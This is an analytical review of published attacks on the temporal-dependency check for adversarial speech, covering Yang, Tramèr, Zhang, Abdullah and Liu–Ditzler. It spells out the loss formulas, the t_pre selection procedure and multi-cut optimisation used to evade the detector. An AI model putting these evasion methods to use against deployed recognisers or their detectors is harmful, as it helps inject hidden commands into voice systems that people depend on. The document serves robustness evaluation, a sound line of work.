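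The beginnings of the transcripts show that later sound also affects earlier letters. The recogniser transcribes the beginning as "this is an adversarial" when the second half is present, but when it is removed, the output ends in "agamsa", which looks more like the speaker's "against the wa" than like the target. The sound before the cut is the same in both passes, so the change must come from removing the later sound, which affects the earlier letters through the backward layer, the decoder or both.

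The check would probably have caught these two clips even if their endings had been right. Without spaces, "this is a agamsa" has 13 letters, and turning it into the first 13 letters of the whole transcript takes six edits, so the CER is 6/13, or 0.46. The same calculation for "okay go please" gives 5/12, or 0.42. The benign clip about the rats scored 0.05.

Yang and colleagues conjectured that the first part alone could not carry the target phrase because of temporal dependency, and that the untouched part disrupted recognition of the first. The printed transcripts fit the second explanation well. But the attack was also needlessly hard. It had to fit a 48-character phrase into half a clip and make the recogniser output nothing for the other half without altering any samples there, a restriction that an attacker who knows the check has no reason to accept.

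### Attacking the two parts separately

The concatenation attack drops the restriction and perturbs both parts. Yang and colleagues tried two versions. One splits the target phrase between the parts, and the other puts the whole phrase in the first part and makes the recogniser output silence for the rest. In both, the attacker optimises each part as if it were a complete recording and then joins the results.

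Their examples start from a clip whose transcript begins "why one morning there came a quantity of people" and ends "set to work in the loft":

| Version | First part alone | Remainder alone | Joined clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase split between the parts | this is an | adversarial example | this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift |
| Whole phrase, then silence | this is an adversarial example | (silence) | this is an adernari eanquatete of pepl and sat to work in the loft |

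Each part works on its own, but the transcript of the joined clip begins like the target phrase and then returns to the speaker's words. Yang and colleagues report that this attack fails but give no success rate.

A recogniser that processes sound in both directions makes this failure likely. Suppose the cut falls after frame m. When the recogniser receives only the second part, its forward state at frame m + 1 starts from a blank initial value. In the joined clip, it starts from the forward state at frame m, which carries information about everything before the cut. Likewise, the backward state at frame m starts from a blank value when the first part is alone, but from the backward state at frame m + 1 in the joined clip. The attacker has therefore tuned each part to internal states that don't occur in the joined clip.

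This explains the changed letters near the join, but it explains "set to work in a lift" less well, because that phrase is at the far end of the clip, where the join's influence should have faded. The small margin by which these attacks succeed probably also contributes, since a slight change in the network's state may be enough to bring back the speaker's words.

Yang and colleagues saw the failure as explicit evidence that temporal dependency is important in audio. They said that joining has a negligible effect on benign recordings and suggested using this contrast for detection, much as in the two-part check they had proposed earlier. The examples support only the narrower conclusion that two perturbations that work separately need not work together. The examples do not show whether an attacker could succeed by optimising the parts together. Even a modest change to the attack, such as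 optimising the remainder with the finished first part already attached, would have removed some of the mismatch.

### One perturbation for both transcripts

The combination attack does optimise them together. It adds the loss of the partial transcript to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

‖δ‖² + c · [CTC(x + δ, t) + CTC((x + δ)_k, t_k)]

Here (x + δ)_k is the first part of the altered clip, and t_k is the beginning of the target phrase t that the recogniser should output for that part. If t is "this is an adversarial example", t_k could be "this is an". If the recogniser outputs t for the whole clip and t_k for the first part, the two texts agree and the check does not detect the attack.

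This attack undercuts an argument that Yang and colleagues made just before presenting it. They wrote that the check is hard to attack even when the attacker knows k, because the process is not differentiable. They were right that it is not differentiable. A tiny change in one audio sample usually leaves the transcript, and therefore the WER, unchanged, so the WER's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

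But the ordinary attack also has a yes-or-no goal with no useful gradient, which is to make the transcript match the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner solved this by minimising the CTC loss instead, and the combination attack does the same for the first part. Gradients can also be computed through the cut in the clip, since they pass unchanged to every sample before it and are zero for every sample after it. With k = 1/2, each step processes one and a half times as much audio as in the ordinary attack, which is a modest increase.

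Yang and colleagues had already overcome a worse case in the same paper when they beat rounding, whose gradient is also zero almost everywhere. They called their approach to the image-style defences "gradient-masking aware", meaning that it allowed for defences that look strong only because they give the attacker no useful gradients. The prefix check needed to be tested with the same caution.

A perturbation that satisfies both losses exists if the attacker is allowed to make it loud enough. In the extreme case, x + δ is a recording of someone saying the target phrase, which should pass the check as easily as any other benign speech. The open question is how quiet the perturbation can be.

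### What the combination attack achieved

Yang and colleagues varied the ratio or ratios the attacker prepared for, k_A, and the ratio the defender used, k_D. For an attacker with several ratios, the objective presumably has one partial loss for each. "Random" means a uniform draw between 0.2 and 0.8. Each cell gives the check's AUC by WER and then by CER, so a low value is good for the attacker:

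| k_A | k_D = 1/2 | k_D = 2/3 | k_D = 3/4 | k_D random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 / 0.518 | 0.957 / 0.965 | 0.943 / 0.951 | 0.889 / 0.882 |
| 2/3 | 0.932 / 0.912 | 0.611 / 0.543 | 0.956 / 0.944 | 0.879 / 0.890 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 / 0.690 | 0.536 / 0.615 | 0.942 / 0.974 | 0.801 / 0.880 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 / 0.682 | 0.653 / 0.664 | 0.633 / 0.653 | 0.785 / 0.832 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 / 0.712 | 0.684 / 0.701 | 0.681 / 0.693 | 0.742 / 0.811 |
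| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 / 0.784 | 0.723 / 0.763 | 0.715 / 0.755 | 0.734 / 0.801 |
| Random | 0.880 / 0.881 | 0.922 / 0.972 | 0.952 / 0.968 | 0.873 / 0.875 |

When the attacker has prepared for the cut that the check uses, the check's AUC at k = 1/2 falls from 0.930 to 0.607 by WER and from 0.933 to 0.518 by CER. If these tests used 50 clips on each side, as the others did, sampling error alone could explain why either value differs from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. The results at k = 2/3 are nearly the same. Most of the first experiments used this basic form of the check, with one fixed cut, and the proposers' own table shows that it stops working when the attacker knows the cut.

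An attacker who prepares for the wrong cut gains nothing. When the defender cuts at 2/3, the attack built for 1/2 gives an AUC of 0.957 by WER, no better for the attacker than ignoring the check. The attack built for 1/2 and 2/3 also fails at 3/4, with an AUC of 0.942, although 2/3 and 3/4 are only about a third of a second apart in a LibriSpeech clip of average length. The search apparently makes the transcripts agree only at the cuts in its objective and leaves the rest of the clip as fragile as before.

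Two missing numbers limit what one can conclude from these values. The first is how often the altered clips still produced the target phrase, which Yang and colleagues do not report alongside the AUCs. If an attack fails so badly that the recogniser outputs the speaker's own words in both passes, the clip is harmless, but it looks benign and pulls the AUC towards 0.5. Failed attacks are unlikely to explain the values fully, because Yang and colleagues describe the attack as performing relatively well at a matching cut.

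The other is distortion, which Yang and colleagues reported for their attacks on the image-style defences but not for the combination attack. The check may have forced the attacker to use a much louder perturbation, which would have been a real if limited benefit, or it may have barely affected the loudness needed.

### Does a random cut rescue the check?

An attack works only at the cuts it includes, so a defender can respond by making the cut unpredictable. Yang and colleagues proposed drawing k_D at random for each clip and concluded that this version "appears to be robust in all cases". Their results support this for an attacker who prepares for a single ratio, where the AUC by WER stays at 0.879 or above.

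The check becomes less reliable when the attacker prepares for more cut ratios. Against random cuts, the AUC by WER falls from 0.889 when the attacker prepares only for 1/2 to 0.801 with two ratios, 0.785 with three, 0.742 with four and 0.734 with five. The AUC by CER falls more slowly, to 0.801, and the AUC by longest common prefix ends at 0.620.

Yang and colleagues describe the opposite trend, saying that the attacker does worse as the number of ratios grows. That is right for a fixed cut. At k_D = 1/2, the AUC by WER rises from 0.607 to 0.736 as the attacker spreads the same search over more ratios. Against a random cut, the benefit of covering more ratios outweighs this loss. When the attacker uses five ratios, randomness no longer helps the defender on the WER, where the AUC is 0.734 for a random cut and between 0.715 and 0.736 for the three fixed ones. Randomness still helps a little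 on the CER.

The five ratios were also a poor choice against this defender. They run from 1/2 to 5/6, while the defender draws from 0.2 to 0.8, so half of the defender's draws fall below the attacker's lowest ratio, and 5/6 lies outside the defender's range. Seven ratios spaced evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 would cover the range much better. It is uncertain whether they would lower the AUC further, because each additional ratio makes the search harder, but 0.734 cannot serve as an estimate of the worst case.

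The more reassuring values of 0.873 and 0.875 come from an attacker who also picks k_A at random, but an attacker need not do this just because the defender does. The values are close to those for an attacker with one fixed ratio, as one would expect if the attacker drew a single ratio per clip and seldom matched the defender's. Carlini and Wagner had handled randomness better by including random noise in the optimisation, which produced clips that survived it. The equivalent here would be to draw a new ratio at every step of the search, so that the finished clip has to work for the whole range.

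Some of the decline may come from the random cut itself, not the attack. A cut at 0.2 leaves less than a second of an average LibriSpeech clip, perhaps two or three words, and one error in so short a text produces a high score even for benign speech. There is some sign of this in the results for the attack built for a cut at 1/2. The AUC against that attack is 0.957 and 0.943 at the two fixed cuts it was not built for, but only 0.889 with random cuts, even though few of them land close to 1/2. Separating the two effects would require the AUC of random cuts against the ordinary attack, which Yang and colleagues do not report.

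A defender could make better use of randomness by testing several cuts per clip, much as Xiao and colleagues compared up to 50 random pairs of patches in a picture. An adversarial clip that passes at half of all possible cuts would pass three independent random cuts only one time in eight. But each cut requires another transcription and gives benign speech another chance to trigger a false alarm. Yang and colleagues tested only one random cut per clip. The line that draws it is disabled in their released scoring script, and the user has to supply one fixed ratio. Anyone who ran the script unchanged was evaluating the version that the combination attack had already defeated.

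### What the proposers claimed

The proposers deserve credit for publishing these numbers. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, most papers proposing new defences in 2018 included no adaptive attack, and this one included three. It prints the table that weakens the case for the fixed cut and gives the full set of attackers in the appendix. The abstract is also carefully worded, claiming resistance only to the adaptive attacks "considered in our experiments".

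Even that limited claim is too strong for the fixed cut, because the attacks considered included the combination attack. The claim fits the random cut better, though an AUC of 0.734 indicates only weak resistance. In their conclusion, Yang and colleagues contrast the image-style defences, which fail against adaptive attacks, with temporal dependency, which they call resistant. The comparison uses a different standard for each. They judged rounding and smoothing by whether an informed attacker could still get the target phrase past them with any amount of distortion, but judged the temporal-dependency check by its average performance over cuts that the attacker had mostly not prepared for.

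Yang and colleagues released code that scores finished clips but includes none of the three attacks, so anyone who wanted to rerun the decisive test had to build an attack from the published formula. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues again optimised the whole and partial transcripts together, and evaded the check.

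## The 2020 attack that optimised whole and partial transcripts together

Tramèr and colleagues included the prefix check among their thirteen cases because it was the only defence outside image classification that they had seen at three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. One of the four, Nicholas Carlini, had co-written the attack behind most of the check's published scores, so the group knew that attack's code well. They read each paper for signs of problems before running anything. The prefix-check paper reported that an attack had failed, which by their reasoning was impossible.

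### An attack with no limit on loudness

If an attacker may add a perturbation of any size, a solution always exists, because the altered clip can simply be a recording of someone saying the target phrase. Tramèr and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker without a limit must eventually succeed, if only by adding so much noise that nobody could recognise the original. When such an attack fails, it is because the search missed a solution that exists, so the failure is not evidence that the defence works.

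The combination attack's objective penalised loud perturbations but set no such limit, and the attack still did not fool the check every time. Tramèr and colleagues call its success rate low. Yang and colleagues reported AUCs for this attack, not success rates, but the AUCs support the same conclusion. If the attack worked perfectly, the two texts would agree exactly for every adversarial clip, giving each one an error rate of zero, the lowest possible score. Only ties would then contribute to the AUC, which would be half the share of benign clips that also score zero, and so at most 0.5. If 60% of benign clips scored zero, for instance, the AUC would be 0.30.

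Even when the attacker optimised for the point where the defender cut the clip, the detection AUCs based on word error rate (WER) and character error rate (CER) stayed above 0.5. So for at least some of the altered clips, the partial and whole transcripts still didn't match at that cut, the only point where the attack was meant to make them match.

The argument applies to random cuts but not to cuts that the attacker ignored. High AUCs on the ignored cuts are not a sign of a mistake, because the attack's objective did not include those cuts. On random cuts, an attacker with no limit on loudness should always be able to bring the AUC down to about 0.5, because real speech scores like real speech wherever it is cut. The strongest attacker in the 2018 paper only reduced the AUC to 0.734, measured by WER.

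### Two guesses about the cause

Tramèr and colleagues had two ideas about what had gone wrong. One concerned the weights. The combination attack multiplies the losses for the whole clip and for its first part by the same constant, c. Tramèr and colleagues would have expected a separate constant for each:

‖δ‖² + c₁ · L(f(x'), t) + c₂ · L(f(x'_pre), t_pre)

Here x' is the altered clip, x'_pre is its first part, t_pre is the text the attacker wants for that part, and L is the CTC loss. With a shared constant, a loss of 0.5 on the whole clip and 5.5 on the first part counts the same as a loss of 3 on each. The search could therefore end with a clip that is reliably transcribed as the target phrase but whose first part is not transcribed as t_pre. With two constants, the attacker can raise c₂ until the first part is transcribed as t_pre too.

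Carlini and Wagner had faced a similar problem within a single transcript. Some characters are harder to produce than others, so a single constant for the whole phrase has to be large enough for the hardest character and is larger than necessary for the rest. In a refined version of their attack, they gave each position its own constant. Together with a better loss function, this lowered the average distortion from −31 to −38 dB, but the resulting clips worked reliably only against greedy decoding.

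The other guess concerned the loop that tightens the distortion bound τ. Tramèr and colleagues knew from experience that this code is hard to debug and thought several of its details could have caused trouble, but did not say which. One possibility is that the loop counted a success whenever the whole clip produced the target phrase, without testing the first part. It would then keep tightening the bound on clips that the consistency check still detects, leaving less and less room to fix them.

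They could confirm neither guess without the attack code, which Yang and colleagues had not released.

### Which text the first part should yield

So Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its published description. They started with equal weights and planned to add a second constant only if the attack needed one. It did not, which counts against their first guess. The loss they minimised was

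L(f(x'), t) + L(f(x'_pre), t_pre)

As printed, it has no term for loudness, so the bound τ alone keeps the perturbation small. Otherwise it looks almost the same as the objective of the combination attack. In the conference version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues say that the most important change was in how they chose t_pre:

1. Transcribe the first part of the current clip and count the characters. Call this number l.
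2. Take the first l characters of the target phrase t. These are t_pre.
3. Compute the two losses and adjust the audio samples to lower their sum.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new clip.

For the clip about the rats, with the target "this is an adversarial example", the first half is initially transcribed as "then good bye said the raps". This has 27 characters, so t_pre is the first 27 characters of the target, "this is an adversarial exam". The length of the partial transcript changes as the audio changes. If it later has 12 characters, t_pre becomes "this is an a".

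Tramèr and colleagues warn against cutting t_pre from the recogniser's current output for the whole clip, although this would follow the check more literally, since the check compares the transcript of the first part with the start of the whole transcript. Early in the search, the recogniser still transcribes the whole clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". The second loss would therefore pull the first half towards "then good bye said the rats" while the first loss pulled the same samples towards "this is an adversarial example". Ordinary speech already passes the check, or nearly does, so the second loss would start close to its minimum and work against every early move away from the speaker's words. The attacker already knows the intended final transcript, so they can optimise the first part towards the start of that text from the beginning. Once the whole clip yields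 the target phrase, the two definitions of t_pre coincide, so the choice affects only how easily the search succeeds.

A fixed share of the target phrase would have been a poor choice for a different reason, since it adds a condition that the check does not impose. In their concatenation attack, Yang and colleagues gave the first part "the first k-portion of adversarial target". If they used the same rule in the combination attack, then at k = 1/2 the first half of the audio had to yield exactly 15 of the 30 characters, "this is an adve". The check compares however many characters the first part yields, so taking l from the recogniser's own output removes the need to match a fixed number.

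This may well be why the earlier attack did so much worse, but nobody outside the original group could check which rule it used. Tramèr and colleagues credit a combination of several details.

Their loop tightened the bound only when the whole clip produced the target phrase and the partial transcript exactly matched the start of that phrase. A deployed detector has to tolerate small differences between the two transcripts, because benign clips produce errors such as "raps" for "rats". An attacker who accepted one wrong letter in the partial transcript could therefore probably have used a slightly quieter perturbation than the paper reports.

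### Three cuts against a random one

This would defeat a check that uses a single known cut, but the combination attack had already brought that check close to chance. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose the hardest version, which draws k at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each clip. They made the attack succeed at k = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 simultaneously, so every clip had to produce four correct transcripts, one of the whole phrase and three of its beginnings.

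The extra computation is modest. The three parts add up to one and a half times the length of the clip, so each step processes two and a half times as much audio as in the ordinary attack. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour per clip on one graphics card of the time, or a few minutes per clip when they made ten at once. If the number of steps stayed the same, a clip that took an hour would take about two and a half hours.

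Optimising an attack for three cuts does not guarantee that it will work at others. Tramèr and colleagues write that they hoped it would also work at the cuts in between, and that in their tests it did. They do not explain why, and the earlier results make this somewhat surprising. A random cut can be as far as one eighth of the clip from the nearest of the three, or about half a second in a LibriSpeech clip of average length. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, an attack built for cuts at 1/2 and 2/3 failed at 3/4, which is only one twelfth of the clip past 2/3.

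The attack probably works partly because it optimises for several cuts at once. The first quarter of the clip has to produce the right letters when nothing follows it, and also when one, two or three more quarters follow. A clip that meets these conditions can hardly depend on one particular ending, which is what the check detects. The detector's tolerance also helps the attack. The transcripts match perfectly at the three prepared cuts, but elsewhere the clip only has to be about as consistent as ordinary speech.

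Where the cuts fall also matters. The three cuts used in 2020 are spread across nearly the whole range of the random draw, whereas the proposers' fixed ratios were all 1/2 or higher. The combination attack had not fully succeeded even at its own cuts, so there was less reason to expect it to succeed between them.

The 2020 attack needed several cut ratios in its loss to beat the random version, but it also needed a search that worked at each ratio. *WaveGuard* attributes the attack's success to the use of several ratios. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues had tried up to five without the same success.

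### One decibel

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues produced the target phrase and fooled the detector on every clip. *WaveGuard* leads with this 100% success rate, but it is the less informative part of the result. If distortion is unlimited, any working attack eventually reaches 100% against any defence. The rate confirms that the new search did not have the old one's fault, but it does not measure how much protection the check gives.

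To measure how much louder the adversarial noise must be to evade the check, Tramèr and colleagues set no maximum distortion and reported the median ℓ∞ distortion of the successful clips. In most of their other tests, they fixed a maximum in advance and counted how often an image classifier still gave the right answer. For the audio attack, they also made the target a chosen phrase, because an attack on speech that accepts any wrong transcript typically ends in a misspelling, which is of little use.

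Without the check, the median distortion was 41 on the 16-bit scale of 65,536 values. With it, the median was 46. The peak of the perturbation therefore rose by about 12%, or

20 · log₁₀(46 / 41) ≈ 1.0 dB

Carlini and Wagner measured 0.1 dB of added distortion for each extra character in the target phrase. Evading the check, even with random cuts, added about 1 dB, the same as making the phrase ten characters longer.

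Tramèr and colleagues call the increase slight and not significantly higher than for baseline defences such as rounding the samples. Measurements by Yang and colleagues, who proposed the check, suggest that it compares less favourably. On LibriSpeech, their informed attacks needed between 10 and 25 dB more distortion to beat averaging, median smoothing, down-sampling and rounding. A perturbation built to survive rounding to multiples of 256 has an ℓ∞ distortion of at least 256, more than five times the median of 46. The two groups used different searches and perhaps different clips, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is wide, and the prefix check appears to be the weakest of the five defences, measured by how much distortion an attacker must add.

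No threshold would have separated the adversarial clips from real speech at the three prepared cuts. The transcripts there agree perfectly, which makes the clips, if anything, more consistent than real speech. Their error rate is zero, so a threshold low enough to flag them would flag every recording.

### What the published account leaves out

Tramèr and colleagues describe this experiment in about two pages of a paper on thirteen defences. They do not say how many clips they attacked, which collection the clips came from or which target phrases they used. They give two medians without any measure of spread. With a small sample, the difference between 41 and 46 could be partly chance, and evading the check could add a few decibels of distortion instead of one. The error would have to be much larger than that for the check to be a good defence, since even an extra 10 dB would only put it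 level with averaging neighbouring samples.

They also do not report how many random cuts they tried on each clip, so it is unclear how thorough that test was. A clip that passes at one random cut may fail at the next. They scored disagreement only by CER, on the grounds that the proposers' measures all perform about equally well. An exact match at the prepared cuts would also evade a check based on WER. Between those cuts, WER could be stricter, because the detector's CER ignores spaces and would not count two words run together as an error.

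The rule for choosing t_pre may also have a loophole. If the first quarter of a clip yields no text, then l is zero, t_pre is empty and the two texts agree trivially. A partial transcript of one or two letters is nearly as easy to match. The paper prints no transcripts, so we cannot tell whether any clips passed this way at k = 0.25. This seems unlikely at k = 0.75, because the last quarter of the audio would have to contain the whole phrase.

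As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the attacker in this test has full access to the recogniser and feeds it digital audio directly. A perturbation this faint might not survive being played aloud in a room, and the experiment does not show whether the check would be harder to evade under those conditions. The attack was tested on only one recogniser, presumably DeepSpeech, since it builds on the 2018 code.

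A NeurIPS reviewer who works in security criticised Tramèr and colleagues on a related point. The reviewer considered the phrase "white box" too vague and wanted each case to state exactly what the attacker can obtain, such as gradients, scores or training data. For the prefix check, the method implies that the attacker needs the recogniser's gradients and a rough idea of where the cuts may fall. The attacker does not need the threshold, because the search aims for perfect agreement, or the random draw, because the finished clip has to work for nearly every possible draw. Keeping either secret would therefore help the defender very little.

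Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks. Before publishing, they contacted the proposers of all thirteen defences, and those behind twelve confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. The paper does not name the exception, so Yang and colleagues were probably, but not certainly, among those who agreed.

### Their two lessons

The first lesson Tramèr and colleagues drew is that small differences in how someone implements an attack can decide whether it works. The formulas for the combination attack and their own differ by a few symbols, but the combination attack only weakened the random check, while theirs fooled it every time. A reader of the 2018 paper could have checked the formula and still believed the result. This is a good reason to publish the attack code along with the defence, since a mistake in the attack makes the defence look better and its proposers have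 little reason to look for one. It is also a good reason to run the unlimited-distortion test on any new attack before drawing conclusions from its failure.

The second lesson is that they think randomness rarely helps a defence unless the defence relies on it in a principled way. They don't define "principled", but the random cut clearly doesn't qualify, because the check works the same way without it. An attacker who can make one clip that passes at nearly every cut does not have to guess the cut, and there was never any evidence that such clips were hard to make.

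Tramèr and colleagues broke two image defences in a similar way. One adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores shift too much, which is close to the idea behind the prefix check. An attack that imitated the scores of a benign image cut the defence's accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the random noise during the search cut it to zero. The other defence blends each image with randomly chosen ones before classifying it. Its proposers had reported an accuracy of about 57% under their own informed attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over several random blends at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending. The prefix check's random cut was even easier to beat, because using three fixed cuts was enough in place of averaging over random ones.

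## Other attacks that passed the check, 2019–2020, and why it had worked

Tramèr and colleagues got past the check by scoring partial transcripts during the search. The check also did poorly against attacks from three other groups, none of which scored partial transcripts. These groups kept the added noise in proportion to the speech, removed faint parts of the recording, or made the recogniser rely less on later sound. All three explained their results in terms of temporal dependency, but they did not mean the same thing by the term.

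### Noise in proportion to the speech

Carlini and Wagner's attack spreads noise over the whole clip, including the pauses, where a listener can easily notice it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency* (2020), limited the change to each sample to a fixed fraction B of that sample's own value:

|δᵢ| < B · |xᵢ|

The attack uses B = 0.2, which limits the change in each audio sample to 20% of its value. A sample with value 5,000 can change by up to 1,000, but one with value 10 can change by only up to 2, so pauses stay nearly silent. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the usual loss for the whole target phrase and clips the change to this limit. The search stops as soon as the recogniser outputs the target phrase, usually after 3 to 15 minutes.

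The limit moves noise out of the pauses but does not require the perturbation to be faint. At the loudest sample of a clip, it allows a change of one fifth of the peak, or −14 dB, compared with the average of −31 dB that Carlini and Wagner reported. When 20 volunteers listened to two of the new clips, 30% heard something abnormal in one and 35% in the other. For clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the shares were 40% and 55%. None of the volunteers heard the target phrase.

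The recogniser was Wav2letter+, NVIDIA's version of a Facebook design. It has 17 convolutional layers and no recurrent layer. The first half of a clip with the target "transfer to bob ten dollars" yielded "transfer to bob", and the first half of one with the target "please delete the last transaction record" yielded "please delete the last". In both cases, the two texts agree perfectly. The AUCs show that other clips were less consistent:

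| k | WER | CER | Longest common prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0.609 |
| 2/3 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 0.885 |
| 3/4 | 0.573 | 0.510 | 0.835 |
| 4/5 | 0.575 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| 5/6 | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.766 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, but six of the fifteen are above 0.75. At k = 2/3, the longest common prefix detected these clips with an AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.826 for Carlini and Wagner's.

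The AUC by WER also varies oddly with the cut, rising from 0.524 at 1/2 to 0.770 at 2/3, then falling to 0.573 at 3/4. The paper does not explain the jump or give the number of clips tested. With 50 adversarial and 50 benign clips, as in the 2018 test, chance alone would seldom produce a jump that large. A defender who cut at 2/3 would have kept a moderately useful detector, so the claim that the attack bypasses the check holds only for some cuts.

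### How much the recogniser explains

Zhang and colleagues print AUCs for Carlini and Wagner's attack beside their own. All fifteen Carlini and Wagner values match, to the third decimal, those that Yang and colleagues had published for DeepSpeech. The older attack therefore ran on a recurrent recogniser and the newer one on a convolutional recogniser, so the drop in AUC from 0.930 to 0.524 at k = 1/2 could come from the change of attack or the change of recogniser.

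The recogniser may well be the cause. A convolutional network has no backward layer to carry information from the end of a clip to its start, so the output for a frame depends only on a window of sound around it. Seventeen stacked layers can make this window several seconds wide, so it may cover much of a four-second clip, but sound near the edge usually has little influence. Removing the second half of the clip should therefore barely change the letters at the start, whatever the attack.

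*Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (2021), a paper on attacks that exploit the limits of human hearing, also suggests that the type of network may matter, noting that optimisation attacks might be less successful against Wav2Letter because it lacks a recurrent layer. This supports the suspicion only indirectly, because it concerns whether an attack reaches its target phrase, not whether the parts of the clip agree.

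The proportional limit might also have helped in its own right, though it was probably not the main reason the attack worked. Many recordings end in a pause, and Carlini and Wagner's attack can fill that pause with noise that the target phrase comes to depend on. The proportional attack can't put much noise there, so cutting off the pause should do it little harm. If this were the main reason, the attack should have done best when the check removed only the last sixth of the clip. Its AUC by WER there was 0.755, a much worse result for the attack than at the halfway cut.

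A simple control would have helped to show whether the clips passed because of the proportional noise or the recogniser. Zhang and colleagues remark that their algorithm turns into Carlini and Wagner's when B exceeds 1, so they could have raised B, attacked Wav2letter+ again and run the check on the new clips. If the AUC had stayed near 0.5 as B grew, the recogniser would have been responsible. They did vary B from 0.1 to 0.5, but reported only how this affected the noise and the running time. Without the control, their result shows that the check can fail on a convolutional recogniser, but gives little reason to credit the proportional noise.

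### Removing sound instead of adding it

Abdullah and colleagues designed their attack to protect telephone callers from automated surveillance. It is untargeted, meaning it succeeds whenever the transcript is wrong. The caller needs no knowledge of the recogniser and at most 15 queries to it, whereas earlier black-box attacks needed hundreds of thousands.

The method has four steps:

1. Split the recording into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform.
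2. Delete every component whose strength is below a threshold.
3. Turn the remaining components back into sound.
4. Transcribe the result, then raise the threshold if the transcript is still right or lower it if the transcript is wrong.

The deleted components are so weak that removing them affects listeners little, but recognisers evidently depend on them. In a listening test with 61 people, average accuracy was 0.90 for altered speech and 0.98 for unaltered speech.

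Abdullah and colleagues tested the check on Google's commercial speech service, using TIMIT recordings of short sentences read aloud. They altered entire clips at one fixed setting "to maximally distort the temporal dependencies". With a cut at k = 1/2, the check's AUC by WER was 0.527 for 266 altered and 534 benign recordings.

A fifth of the altered clips yielded no text, whole or halved. Two empty transcripts agree, so these clips would have passed the check automatically. Abdullah and colleagues discarded them to avoid overstating their attack's success. If the 266 clips include the discarded ones, about 213 remained. That still gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.57, much narrower than for the other tests of the check.

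The low score is likely because the sound before the cut is equally degraded in both passes, so the recogniser can make the same mistake twice, and the check does not flag a repeated mistake. The attack also has no target phrase that a perturbation must maintain against the speaker's words. The AUC gives little sign that degraded speech leaves the recogniser undecided between letters and therefore more easily affected by the cut.

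Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the direction in which errors spread also matters. Abdullah and colleagues altered a single speech sound and measured how much of the sentence changed. They estimate that one altered sound caused errors in about seven of the next ten words on Facebook's Wit service, but only about two on Google's. Errors that spread forwards don't trigger the prefix check, because those before the cut appear in both transcripts and those after it aren't compared.

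This test has the same weakness as the one on Wav2letter+. Abdullah and colleagues compare their AUC of 0.527 with the 0.936 that Yang and colleagues obtained on DeepSpeech, but nobody had shown that the check could catch any attack on Google's service. They also don't report the error rates behind the AUC. If Google's service often gave inconsistent transcripts for ordinary speech, the check would have scored badly against almost any attack.

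The result nonetheless contradicts Pin-Yu Chen's claim that the check would also withstand black-box attacks. The practical damage is limited, because an untargeted attack cannot make a smart speaker carry out a command the attacker has chosen. The risk is greater for anyone who relied on the check to protect the accuracy of transcripts.

### Making the recogniser rely less on later sound

In *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (December 2020), Liu and Ditzler attacked the version of DeepSpeech with a backward layer. They reasoned that removing the end of a clip would do little harm if the backward layer's states contributed little to the output.

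Each direction of DeepSpeech's recurrent layer is an LSTM. At every frame it computes four internal quantities, called gates, which control what it forgets, stores and outputs. Each gate depends on a sum of two contributions:

W_z · x_t + U_z · h

Here x_t is the input for the current frame, h is the hidden state from the neighbouring frame, and W_z and U_z are fixed tables of numbers for gate z. In the backward direction, h carries information about later sound.

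Suppose the current frame contributes 1 to a gate's sum and the hidden state contributes 4. If a cut resets the hidden state to zero, the sum drops from 5 to 1. If the contributions are 4 and 1 instead, it drops only from 5 to 4. Liu and Ditzler steer the audio towards the second situation by adding this term to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

Σ_z Σ_t ( ‖U_z · h_t‖² − ‖W_z · x_t‖² )

The sums run over the four gates and all the frames. The term penalises a large contribution from the backward hidden state and rewards a large one from the current frame. The attacker can't change W_z or U_z, so they have to search for audio that makes the first contribution small and the second large. They don't need to know where the defender will cut the audio.

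A weight α between 0 and 1 balances the original objective, Φ₁, against the new term, Φ₂. The printed formula is

α · Φ₁ / (Φ₁ + Φ₂) + (1 − α) · Φ₂ / (Φ₁ + Φ₂)

The program can't have minimised exactly this expression. At α = 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every clip, so gradient descent would have no direction to follow, and anyone rebuilding the attack from the formula would run into this problem. Yet Liu and Ditzler report successful clips at that setting. The program may have treated the denominators as fixed scaling factors, which would give a sensible weighted sum.

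The test used the 100 Common Voice clips that Carlini and Wagner had released. Longer clips had longer target phrases, from "hello google" for the shortest to "hello google please cancel my medical appointment" for the longest. At α = 0.1 and k = 1/2, the AUC was 0.66 by WER and 0.62 by CER. With 100 clips in each class, the confidence interval for 0.66 is about 0.59 to 0.74, so the check still worked slightly better than chance.

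Their transcripts at successive cuts show the effect more clearly than the AUC does. These are for the medium target phrase:

| Share of the clip kept | Liu and Ditzler's clip | Carlini and Wagner's clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | ti is an dver | the ma n dver |
| 0.50 | this is an adversai | the man everycont oude |
| 0.75 | this is an adversarialea | this i an adversariral |
| 0.95 | thi is an adversarial exampl | the i an edvery conti oudisarial exampley |
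| 1.00 | this is an adversarial exampl | this is an adversarial example |

The transcript of the left-hand clip grows as the recogniser receives more sound, much as it would for ordinary speech. When the clip is cut at the halfway point, only one of the transcript's 16 letters, not counting spaces, differs from the start of the full transcript, a character error rate (CER) of 0.06. For the older attack, the figure is 15 out of 19, or 0.79.

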